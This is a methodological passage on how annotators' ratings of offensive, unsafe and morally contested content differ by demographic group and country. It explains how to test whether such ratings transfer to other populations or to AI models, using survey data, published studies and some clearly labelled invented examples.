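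The monotonic precision area measures whether higher scores mean more severe items. For each score, the researcher goes through the lower scores from the bottom up. At each one, she subtracts the highest precision found so far from the precision of the score she is examining. She then adds up the differences. For Group A's score of 2, this gives (0.5 − 0.1) + (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6. Group A's totals for scores 1 to 4 are 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, which sum to 4.0. Dividing by 6, the highest possible sum on a five-score scale, gives 0.67. Group B's total is 0.8 at each of these scores, which gives 3.2/6 = 0.53. If precision falls as the score rises, the differences are negative and lower the result.

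The weighted recall area measures whether a group separates unsafe items from safe ones. At each score, the researcher multiplies the share of unsafe images that got exactly that score by the share of safe images that got a lower one, then adds up the products. For Group A this is

(0.12 × 0.36) + (0.20 × 0.64) + (0.28 × 0.84) + (0.36 × 0.96) = 0.75.

If she picked one unsafe and one safe image at random, there would be a 75 per cent chance that Group A had scored the unsafe one higher, and an 84 per cent chance that Group B had. Group B is better at telling unsafe images from safe ones, but among the images it scores above 0, a higher score doesn't mean an image is more likely to be unsafe. In simulations with a similar pattern, Mishra and colleagues found that standard rank correlations barely changed while the monotonic precision area dropped sharply.

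Scale habits still affect the first measure to some extent. Under the published code, someone who gives every unsafe image a 4 and every safe image a 0 gets a perfect 1 for weighted recall but only 0.17 for monotonic precision, because they never use the middle of the scale. Mishra and colleagues list such habits as one possible cause of a low result, and advise looking at the distribution of scores before drawing conclusions.

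The Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision when the trained raters' verdicts were the reference, although they separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups. When the same ratings were compared with the crowd's judgement instead, the Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may overlook kinds of severity that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the guidelines may cover them.

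The results also depend on the content. These are the monotonic precision areas for whole ethnic groups, with the trained raters as the reference:

| | Sexual | Violent | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters ranked last on sexual images but second on violent ones, so a general habit of using the scale differently is unlikely to explain their low overall result. They may view sexual content differently from the people who wrote the guidelines.

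Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups with low scores. They recommend looking at the images behind a low score and doing qualitative research to find out why a group's judgements differ. But they also suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group to improve feedback for guideline-based training. That keeps the groups balanced but removes the members who differ most from the reference. This makes sense when raters are applying guidelines, but not when a researcher wants to know what each group thinks.

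### How much demographics explain

Pei and Jurgens found clear differences between demographic groups in POPQUORN. For offensiveness, 262 people each rated about 50 of 1,500 comments from 1 to 5, and for politeness, 506 people rated emails on a similar scale. The table gives some of the estimated differences in points, adjusted for the item and the other characteristics.

| | Offensiveness | Politeness |
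|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White, compared with Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Non-binary people, compared with men | −0.24 | −0.05 (not significant) |

Ratings of both offensiveness and politeness differed by race and age. Men and women didn't differ significantly on offensiveness and differed very little on politeness, but non-binary people rated comments as less offensive than men did.

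Black annotators and those aged 60 to 64 gave higher numbers on both the offensiveness and politeness scales, although a high number is unfavourable on the first and favourable on the second. They may have found the comments more offensive and the emails more polite, but a preference for high numbers would produce the same pattern. Anchoring vignettes could have helped to decide between these explanations.

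The model also accounts for differences between items but not between individual annotators. The ten age bands had only about 26 offensiveness raters each. If people's personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two bands has a standard error of about 0.14, nearly three times the 0.05 that Pei and Jurgens report for the 60–64 band. The gap of 0.31 would still be barely significant, but smaller ones might not be.

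A real difference between groups may still be of little help in predicting one person's judgement. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets of subjective judgements. In none of them did annotators' characteristics (demographics and sometimes also attitudes and behaviour) explain more than 10.6 per cent of the variation in ratings. For POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, they explained 2.9 per cent and the comments themselves about 29 per cent, leaving roughly two-thirds unexplained. Similar characteristics explained 72 per cent of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

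These results are compatible with POPQUORN's. If two equally large groups differ by 0.3 points on average, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, group membership explains only about 2 per cent of the variation. The difference will be statistically significant in a large enough study, but a random member of the stricter group has only about a 58 per cent chance of giving a higher rating than a random member of the other.

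In the study by Mishra and colleagues, 35 people rated an image that an AI system had generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". Women gave it an average of 2.8 and men 2.1, but the ratings overlapped, ranging from 1 to 4 among women and from 0 to 4 among men. Gender explains about 15 per cent of the variation in these ratings, even though the image was an example of how groups differ.

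The ecological fallacy is the assumption that individuals resemble their group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans to test whether group information helps to predict individuals' ratings. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random.

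Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues scored predictions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels and has a maximum of 100. For women, the basic model scored 62.2, the model with real gender groups 62.3 and the model with shuffled groups 62.4. No group showed a significant improvement. This is a demanding test because the model already had about 20 ratings from each person, which may leave little for their group to add. The researchers also note that the comments covered toxicity in general, and that group membership may matter more when the content is about the group.

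Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, answered part of the first objection by testing models on people whose ratings the models had never seen. They trained a language model on five kinds of judgement, including offensiveness and chatbot safety. Some of the data came from POPQUORN, which two of the researchers, Pei and Jurgens, had created. When the model already had ratings from a person, adding that person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but adding an identification number improved them much more. For new people, demographic details gave no real improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain had come mainly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, which the model could use like an identification number.

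Other researchers still find demographics useful. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports strong associations between age and toxicity ratings and between race and politeness ratings, but only a weak demographic signal in chatbot safety ratings from DICES. The lynching tree conversation also comes from DICES, so the signal can be weak across a whole dataset even when the gap on one item is wide. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that group characteristics matter most in socially sensitive tasks. *Who and What?* (2026) looks for such patterns by testing how up to 19 annotator characteristics interact with more than 300 features of the text.

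A researcher should therefore still recruit annotators from different groups and record who they are, because she needs this information to estimate each group's average rating and to find the items on which the groups disagree. She shouldn't use it to guess an individual's ratings, or assume that a few members represent their whole group.

### Learning from individual annotators

Models can instead learn each annotator's pattern from that person's own answers. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled by moral foundation. For each of the five foundations, the annotators noted whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Most tweets had labels from only three or four people.

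Ren and colleagues compared how well three models predicted individual labels. The first made the same prediction for every annotator and had a macro F1 score of 62.6. The second gave each annotator a fixed leaning towards "virtue", "vice" or "neither", using only three numbers per person for each foundation, and scored 66.8. The third also let the annotator's response depend on what the tweet said, and scored 72.8.

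The second model's improvement could come from habits similar to scale habits, such as a reluctance to call anything moral. The third model's further improvement suggests that people also interpret particular tweets differently. Even the fixed leanings varied with the subject. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets both leaned towards "vice" for care, but for fairness one leaned towards "neither" and the other towards "virtue". A single correction for each person, like the one that would work for Ben, would not account for this variation between subjects.

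Knowing who the annotator was helped most with authority and purity, and least with fairness. Ren and colleagues link this to people across the political spectrum agreeing more about care and fairness, but they couldn't test this explanation because they had no demographic or political information about the annotators. The annotators also identified only which values a tweet expressed, not whether they shared those values or how serious a violation was.

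The most detailed model was worse at predicting a single combined label for each tweet. Ren and colleagues produced that label by averaging the model's predictions for all 23 annotators, including many who had only labelled tweets on other topics. Predicting individual annotators well therefore doesn't settle how to combine the predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by how often they agree with each other instead of by demographics. Such groups may describe the disagreement within a pool better, but a census doesn't record their share of the population, so researchers can't use them to reweight the pool's ratings into a national average.

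## Testing whether the ratings hold for another population

Suppose a researcher has good American ratings and wants to know what Indonesians think. She can treat each American rating as a prediction, ask Indonesians to rate the same items and measure how far off the predictions are. If the errors are small enough for her purpose, the ratings transfer. She should check each content category separately, because American ratings may predict Indonesian views of adultery well but be far off on alcohol.

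### Using Americans to predict other countries

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table shows the percentage who called each behaviour morally unacceptable and, in brackets, the error from using the American figure to predict that percentage. The last column averages that error over all the other countries.

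| | US | Indonesia | Sweden | Lowest and highest country | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 90 | 92 (2) | 77 (13) | 53–92 | 16 |
| Using marijuana | 23 | 91 (68) | 59 (36) | 19–91 | 32 |
| Gambling | 29 | 89 (60) | 32 (3) | 27–89 | 23 |
| Viewing pornography | 52 | 85 (33) | 36 (16) | 20–85 | 15 |
| Having an abortion | 47 | 93 (46) | 5 (42) | 5–93 | 24 |
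| Homosexuality | 39 | 93 (54) | 5 (34) | 5–96 | 25 |
| Drinking alcohol | 16 | 83 (67) | 7 (9) | 7–83 | 19 |
| Getting a divorce | 23 | 45 (22) | 4 (19) | 4–65 | 14 |
| Using contraceptives | 8 | 28 (20) | 1 (7) | 1–48 | 10 |
| Mean error | | 41 | 20 | | 20 |

The American figures are off by about 41 points on average for Indonesia and 20 for Sweden. They are closest for Canada and Poland, at about 11 points each, but the error on abortion for Canada is still 28 points.

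Indonesians condemned all nine behaviours more often than Americans did, but by differing amounts. Adding 41 points to every American figure would only halve the mean error, to about 20 points, and would imply that 131 per cent of Indonesians condemn affairs. Swedes condemned marijuana far more often than Americans did and abortion far less often, so they aren't simply more lenient.

The American figures predict the order of the nine behaviours slightly better for Indonesia than for Sweden (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.56), but they are twice as far off on the percentages for Indonesia. A researcher who only wants to know which behaviours people condemn most might therefore reach a different conclusion about whether the figures transfer from one who needs the percentages.

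A different source country can give much better predictions. Nigeria's figures predict Indonesia's with a mean error of 11 points, and Germany's predict Sweden's with a mean error of 9. But the researcher can only find out which source country predicts well by collecting some data in the country whose figures she wants to predict.

Affairs come closest to a shared judgement, since at least half the adults in every country condemned them. But the United States is near the top of the range, so its figure is too high for 22 of the other 24 countries. The low average error for contraceptives is a little misleading. In most countries hardly anyone condemned them, so any low prediction would have a small average error, but the American figure of 8 per cent is far too low for India (48 per cent) and Nigeria (47 per cent).

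When countries are weighted equally, the country people live in explains about a third of the variation in whether they condemn homosexuality, but only about 6 per cent of the variation in whether they condemn affairs. So one country can be a fair proxy for another on some subjects but not on others.

These percentages measure how many people condemn an act, not how wrong they think it is. Two countries where 90 per cent of people condemn affairs may still differ on whether affairs are a minor failing or a terrible wrong. Respondents could also answer "not a moral issue". In Australia 43 per cent chose this for gambling, and a severity scale would have forced many of them to rate something they don't judge in moral terms.

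The American survey asked whether behaviours were "morally wrong", while the others asked whether they were "morally unacceptable". Its respondents were also members of a standing panel, whereas interviewers questioned Indonesians face to face and Swedes by phone, and people may give more respectable answers to an interviewer. These differences could account for a gap of a few points, but hardly for one of 67 points.

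### Rankings of harmful content in eight countries

Jiang and colleagues' survey of Facebook users provides severity scores for online content, with 66 types of harmful content ranked in each of eight countries. Clickbait ranked last in six countries and second to last in Vietnam and Egypt, while marijuana sales varied most in rank. For 18 of the 66 types, the highest and lowest ranks differed by at least 33 places, half the length of the list. The widest gaps, of 45 places, were for the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury.

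Chance produces some of this spread. The American upset ratings had a margin of error of about plus or minus six places. Even if eight countries had identical views, similar margins of error would make the highest and lowest ranks of a typical item differ by about nine places. The answers about money are probably noisier, but noise is unlikely to explain most of the gaps of 33 or more. If the countries had ranked the items at random, the average gap would have been about 51 places. The gaps for most types are well below that, so the countries agreed a good deal.

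Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed more about the most and least severe types than about those in the middle. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a type can reach the very top or bottom of the combined ranking only if most countries put it there. A type can land in the middle either because every country ranks it about 33rd or because half rank it 10th and half 56th. The agreement at the extremes is real, but a researcher can't know in advance whether a new item belongs there.

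Agreement also varied by topic. The table shows the median rank of the types within some topics, where 1 is the most severe.

| | US | Other seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups, such as children | 5.5 | 9–18.5 |
| Financial harm | 15.5 | 15–22 |
| Violence | 23 | 27–46 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 27 | 15–42 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 21.5–43.5 |
| Regulated goods | 42 | 23–48.5 |
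| Platform abuse and spam | 59.5 | 56.5–61.5 |

American ranks are a decent guide to how people elsewhere rank spam and financial harm, but a worse guide to how they rank violence. The median rank for violence was 23 in the United States and 27 in Brazil, but between 40 and 46 in the other six countries. The category covers graphic posts, such as pictures of mutilated bodies, so the difference doesn't mean that people in those countries care less about violence itself. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their American perspective probably influenced how they sorted the types into topics.

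They then looked for groups of similar countries and found five: Brazil and the United States, India and the Philippines, Vietnam and Indonesia, Egypt alone, and Turkey alone. If these groups were distinct, a researcher could survey one country in each group and apply its ratings to the rest of that group.

The evidence for distinct groups is weak. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the countries fit their groups with the silhouette score, which for one country is

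(*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*,

where *a* is its average distance from the other members of its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and 0 if a country is as close to another group as to its own. The average here was 0.13, and that was the best result for any number of groups.

As a check on their grouping, Jiang and colleagues note that rankings from countries in the same group correlated above 0.8. But rankings from five pairs of countries in different groups did too, and four of those pairs had more similar rankings than Vietnam and Indonesia, which share a group.

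| Pair | Same group? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| India and the Philippines | Yes | 0.89 |
| Brazil and the United States | Yes | 0.88 |
| The United States and the Philippines | No | 0.84 |
| India and Egypt | No | 0.82 |
| Brazil and the Philippines | No | 0.81 |
| The Philippines and Egypt | No | 0.81 |
| Vietnam and Indonesia | Yes | 0.81 |
| The Philippines and Indonesia | No | 0.81 |

The lowest correlation, between Egypt and Vietnam, was still 0.63. The eight countries seem to vary along several dimensions more than they fall into five distinct groups, so the researcher shouldn't skip a country because it shares a group with one she has already surveyed. Jiang and colleagues warn against explaining the differences by cultural stereotypes, since their survey didn't ask people for their reasons.

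### Offensive language in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) tested whether ratings carry over between populations for individual comments rather than broad types of content. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 English-language social-media comments were. Each person rated about 40 comments on a five-point scale, and each comment had at least three raters from every region. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns.

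The same researchers analysed the regional differences in a companion study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, though the differences were fairly small. The average rating was highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19, and lowest in Oceania and in a group of mostly East Asian countries, at 0.80. The regions still differed, but somewhat less, among the half of participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language.

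In this study, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, countries for 2.9 per cent and regions for 0.7 per cent. Country mattered far less than in Pew's question about homosexuality, perhaps because of who took part. All participants had to read English well, and someone in Cairo who does online surveys in English may have more in common with a participant in Sydney than most Egyptians have with most Australians. The 2.9 per cent also covers only differences between countries' average ratings, so it leaves out disagreements between countries over particular comments.

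Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group (defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation). *D3CODE* measures this disagreement by the standard deviation of the regions' majority labels, which was 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for a random selection and 0.31 for comments expressing moral sentiments. The random selection was drawn from comments that had divided earlier annotators, so comments about social groups divided the regions more than a sample already known to be contentious. In one comment, the writer complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Most annotators found it offensive in four regions, including North America, and inoffensive in the other four, including Western Europe.

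Such splits are weak evidence about any single comment, because a region's label may rest on only three people. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in each of two regions would find a comment offensive. A majority of three raters will call it offensive only 65 per cent of the time, so the two regions will get different labels 46 per cent of the time even though opinion is split the same way in both. Comments about social groups may divide people within each region more evenly, which would also make the regional labels less stable. Raters from the same region agreed only slightly more than raters from different regions, scoring between 0.09 and 0.14 compared with between 0.09 and 0.11, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

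Davani and colleagues found that individuals' concern about care (avoiding harm to others) and purity accounted for part of the differences between regions. People who scored a point above their own country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and those who scored a point above it on purity rated them 0.05 points more offensive. Both effects are modest. A country's average score on care or purity had no significant effect of its own. A person's own values may therefore predict their ratings better than their country's average values do.

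A pool can also be unusual in ways unrelated to culture, such as age. Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, below 0.6 on average, but more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half in every other country. Davani and colleagues can't tell whether the low ratings reflect Chinese norms or this particular group.

### Items that only some cultures find unsafe

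A developer can't work out from average differences how many dangerous items a narrow pool of raters would miss. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tried to count these items by reanalysing eight datasets, including *D3CODE* and Jiang and colleagues' data. They placed raters' countries on a map of cultural values with two axes, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They grouped the countries by cultural zone and by quarter of the map.

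In six of the eight datasets, adding a rater's cultural zone improved predictions that already used age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. It reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5 per cent on average. In most of the datasets, about 10 per cent of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one quarter, so a pool that left out that quarter would have labelled them safe. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, this applied to 2 of the 66 items.

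The method uses the number of raters in each quarter who called an item unsafe to estimate the probability that most people there would agree. In one example, a comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quarter found it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quarter did. The estimated probability that most people would find it offensive is 98 per cent in the first and 0.2 per cent in the second. Saakyan and colleagues multiply the probability that one quarter finds the item unsafe by the probabilities that the others don't. For this comment, the result is 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.98. They count any item with a result above 0.5.

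Some items pass that threshold by chance. Suppose two quarters have three raters each, and opinion on an item is evenly divided in both. The item would still count as culturally sensitive 22 per cent of the time. Clear-cut items are much less likely to be counted by mistake, and many items had more than three raters per quarter, but some of the 10 per cent is probably noise. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the figure falls to about 3 per cent. Saakyan and colleagues describe their results as a rough estimate, partly because the quarters combine very different countries.

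### Evidence for shared judgements

People in different societies also agree about a lot. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that every culture will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions.

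To test this, Curry and colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of these seven behaviours and found only approval. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world. The supplementary material also describes an earlier survey of people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general agreement on the relative seriousness of various offences.

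This is good evidence that some moral judgements have the same direction everywhere. It would be surprising to find a country where helping one's family counted as a vice. But it doesn't establish how serious it is to neglect a relative, or whether loyalty to a relative outweighs fairness to a stranger. Societies that approve of respecting possessions may also have different rules about what belongs to whom. The theory also neglects disgust and purity, as *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out, and so leaves out a large area of disagreement. Several of Pew's most divisive questions concern sex and drugs, where purity may matter a good deal.

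Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found a shared order more directly. They analysed the answers that 70,000 visitors to a website about moral dilemmas gave to three stories. In each story, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person.

| | How the one person dies | Average share who would sacrifice them |
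|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley goes onto a side track and hits a worker there | 81% |
| Loop | The same, but the worker's body is what stops the trolley | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes a large man in front of the trolley | 51% |

The stories came out in this order in all 42 countries. Willingness to sacrifice one person varied, with Americans among the most willing and people in China and Japan among the least. The difference between Switch and Loop seemed to be much the same everywhere, but the difference between Loop and Footbridge varied between countries. Small samples can't explain this variation, because it was greater among the countries with the largest samples.

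The participants chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues estimate that about a third were young men with a college education. Sampling similar people from each country could make the countries look more alike than they are. Countries can also agree on the order of three stories much more easily than on the order of 66 types of content. Still, 42 countries would almost never produce the same order by chance. The result also fits the crime surveys, in which people agreed more on order than on level, both within and between countries.

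The same website had earlier asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to MIT News, the three strongest preferences worldwide were to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) describes three large clusters of countries, and the preference for the young was weaker in the mostly Asian cluster.

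Agreement on such choices may depend partly on how the website posed them. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-style format, and they got different results with a revised one. A format that pushes people towards certain answers may do so in every country, and the researcher will then mistake a shared reaction to the question for a shared moral view. She can guard against this by asking about some items in two ways.

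### Differences within a country and over time

A country isn't a single population either. In Pew's survey, the gap between two groups in the same country was sometimes as wide as the gap between countries:

- In Mexico, 70 per cent of adults without a secondary education condemned marijuana use, compared with 39 per cent of those with one.
- In Greece, 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women condemned homosexuality.
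- In South Korea and Spain, women were 22 points more likely than men to condemn pornography.
- In the United States, 59 per cent of Protestants and 34 per cent of Catholics condemned homosexuality.

These gaps matter when a researcher recruits online. If everyone in her Mexican pool had finished secondary school, about 39 per cent would condemn marijuana, well below the national figure of 56 per cent. She might conclude that Mexicans are closer to Americans (23 per cent) than they are, because she had surveyed the Mexicans who most resemble Americans.

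Members of the same religion can hold different views in different countries. Abortion was unacceptable to 93 per cent of Muslims in Indonesia but only a third of Muslims in Israel, and to 40 per cent of Christians in Spain but 7 per cent in Sweden. A researcher therefore can't assume that ratings from Spanish Christians hold for Christians elsewhere.

Ratings also change over time, and not always in the same direction. In Kenya, 59 per cent of adults called divorce morally unacceptable in 2013, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. In India the figure rose from 53 to 65 per cent, mostly because of a change among women. Kenya's 2013 figure was 29 points away from its 2025 figure, while the American figure for 2025 (23 per cent) was only 7 points away. The American figure was close by coincidence, since American figures were poor predictors of Kenyan answers to most other questions, but the comparison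 still shows that old local data can be worse than recent foreign data.

### A small transfer test

Before using existing ratings in a new country, a researcher can test them on a few dozen people there. She should first decide how large an error she can accept in each category, and whether the level of the ratings must match or only their order.

She then needs about 20 items per category, from mild to very serious. These should include some that she expects people to disagree about, such as comments about religious or sexual groups. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models they had trained on existing ratings could help pick out culturally sensitive items but couldn't reliably replace raters from each culture.

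She should also ask local people to suggest items. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI systems across cultures and languages, has categories for things like gift-giving taboos and misused honorifics. It treats all its categories of cultural appropriateness as dependent on place. Three Bengali-speaking volunteers annotated its items for Bangladesh. Three people are enough to spot a taboo the researcher had missed, but too few to estimate how seriously Bangladeshis take it.

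For recruitment, Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording where people were born or have lived longest, because they may have moved to their current country recently. Researchers should also balance the sample by age, gender and education, and by religion where it is likely to matter. They should check the translation with local speakers and include a few anchoring vignettes to show how participants use the rating scale.

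At the same time, she should collect new ratings from the *original* population. No two samples agree perfectly, even in one country, and without this comparison she could mistake ordinary noise for a cultural difference. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), a dataset of hateful and harmless images with text, Chinese annotators labelled 63 per cent of the items as hate speech and Americans 51 per cent, but agreement within each of the five countries was also limited, with alphas from 0.39 to 0.47. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) uses a similar safeguard, comparing agreement between pairs of countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of annotators. Closely related countries agreed well by this standard, while culturally distant ones agreed significantly less than the random groups did.

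Suppose she tests American ratings in another country on a scale from 0 to 4 and gets these invented results:

| | Average difference | Average size of error | Error for new American sample | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Fraud | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Nudity | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first column lets positive and negative differences cancel out, and the second ignores their direction. For violence, the American ratings predict the new country's ratings almost as well as they predict other Americans' ratings, so she can use them. For fraud, people in the new country gave lower ratings but ranked the items in nearly the same order. A general habit of giving low ratings is unlikely to be the reason, because it should have lowered their ratings of violence too. She could subtract 0.7 from the American ratings of fraud if the correction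 also works on items she didn't use to calculate it.

For nudity, people in the new country rated some items much higher than Americans did and others much lower. These differences average to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the column of average differences would miss them. No simple correction will fix this, so she needs to collect local ratings for the whole category.

The precision of the test depends mainly on the number of people. Suppose 30 people in each country all rate the same 20 items, with the variances from the invented table in the previous section. The average difference for a category then has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Sixty people in each country would reduce the margin to about 0.2. Doubling the number of items instead would barely change it, because a few unusually strict people affect every item they rate. More items would still help show whether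 a result depends on a few odd examples.

A result of 0.1 with a margin of 0.3 rules out a difference of half a point, which may be all she needs. She should store the date with the ratings and repeat part of the test every few years, starting with the categories in which opinion is changing fastest.

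## Comparing an AI model with the ratings

A researcher can test an AI model in much the same way as she tests ratings from another country. She gives the model the same items, question and scale as the annotators, has it rate each item several times, and measures how far its answers are from theirs. She first has to decide whether to ask for the model's own rating ("How serious is this?") or a prediction ("How serious would British adults say this is?"), because a model may do well at one and badly at the other.

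### Four measures

Suppose a platform removes posts whose average human rating is 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. A researcher has human ratings of six posts and wants to know whether a model could stand in for the annotators.

| Post | People's mean | Model's mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at a referee | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| A shop owner's fake review of his own shop | 1.2 | 2.1 | +0.9 |
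| A nude photograph shared by its subject | 1.6 | 2.4 | +0.8 |
| Fake concert tickets | 2.4 | 3.3 | +0.9 |
| A false cure for diabetes | 2.9 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
| A nude photograph shared without consent | 3.2 | 3.9 | +0.7 |

The model's ratings have a correlation of 0.997 with people's ratings and put the posts in exactly the same order. But the model rates every post too harshly, which the correlation doesn't measure.

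The model's average error is 0.8 points. A program that gave every post a 2 would do almost as well, with an average error of 0.87, even though it rates swearing and fraud the same. But subtracting 0.8 from all the model's ratings would cut its average error to 0.07. The researcher needs both measures to see that the model is far more useful than the program, provided the correction also works on new posts.

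The platform cares about which posts come down. It would remove three posts based on people's ratings and five based on the model's, so the two agree on four posts out of six. If the model had removed five posts at random, they would have agreed on half the posts on average, which gives a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of (0.67 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.33. Both of the model's mistakes are wrongful removals, of the fake review and the first nude photograph. Another model might have the same kappa but wrongly leave posts up, so the researcher should count the two kinds of mistake separately. She should also test plenty of posts near the cut-off, since almost any model will agree with people about the extremes.

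The fourth measure compares the full spread of human ratings with the model's. In an earlier example, ten annotators split over a nude photograph. Suppose one model gives it a 2 every time. Suppose another is asked what share of people would choose each rating, and it gives the percentages in the last row.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 2.0 |
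| First model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Second model | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 1.8 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the percentages. It is 1, the worst possible result, for the first model, which predicts only ratings that no annotator gave, and 0.3 for the second. The earth mover's distance is the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one spread into the other. It is 1.8 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. The second model represents the disagreement much better, even though its mean is slightly wrong and the first model's is exactly right.

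### Computing the noise ceiling

No model can match human averages perfectly, because the averages themselves depend partly on who happened to answer. If different people rate each item, the highest correlation to expect is

ceiling = √[item variance / (item variance + other variance / *n*)],

where *n* is the number of raters per item. In the invented variance table given earlier, the items account for 1.00 of the variance and everything else for another 1.00. With five raters per item, the ceiling is √(1.00/1.20) = 0.91. With one rater it is 0.71, and with 30 it is 0.98. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore about as good as possible on a dataset with five raters per item, but leaves room for improvement on one with 30.

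A model can also beat a typical annotator just by learning roughly what people think on average. In the same invented data, one person's ratings of all the items would correlate at only about 0.78 with the population's average, and such a model would easily do better. A claim that a model predicts moral judgements "better than humans" may therefore mean very little.

### The high correlations and what they hid

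The best-known comparison is in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. GPT-3.5 rated 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The model still differed from people in some cases, such as not condemning coaches who rooted for the opposing team and judging killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

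Dillion, Tandon and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote". They also warned that models are probably most accurate about Western English speakers and tend to reduce a range of opinions to one.

The wide range of acts helps explain the high correlation. Suppose a model's ratings differ from the human means by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the human means have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation will be 0.97. Among items of similar severity, where the human means have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same errors produce a correlation of 0.71. A model can distinguish rescue from theft and still rank frauds poorly, so the researcher should calculate the correlation within each content category.

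Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with predictions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The correlations were high again, but the predictions differed clearly from the human average in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

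One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because averages over many people rarely coincide, and a single person would also reuse a few scores. But it matters that the models gave identical scores to situations with very different human ratings.

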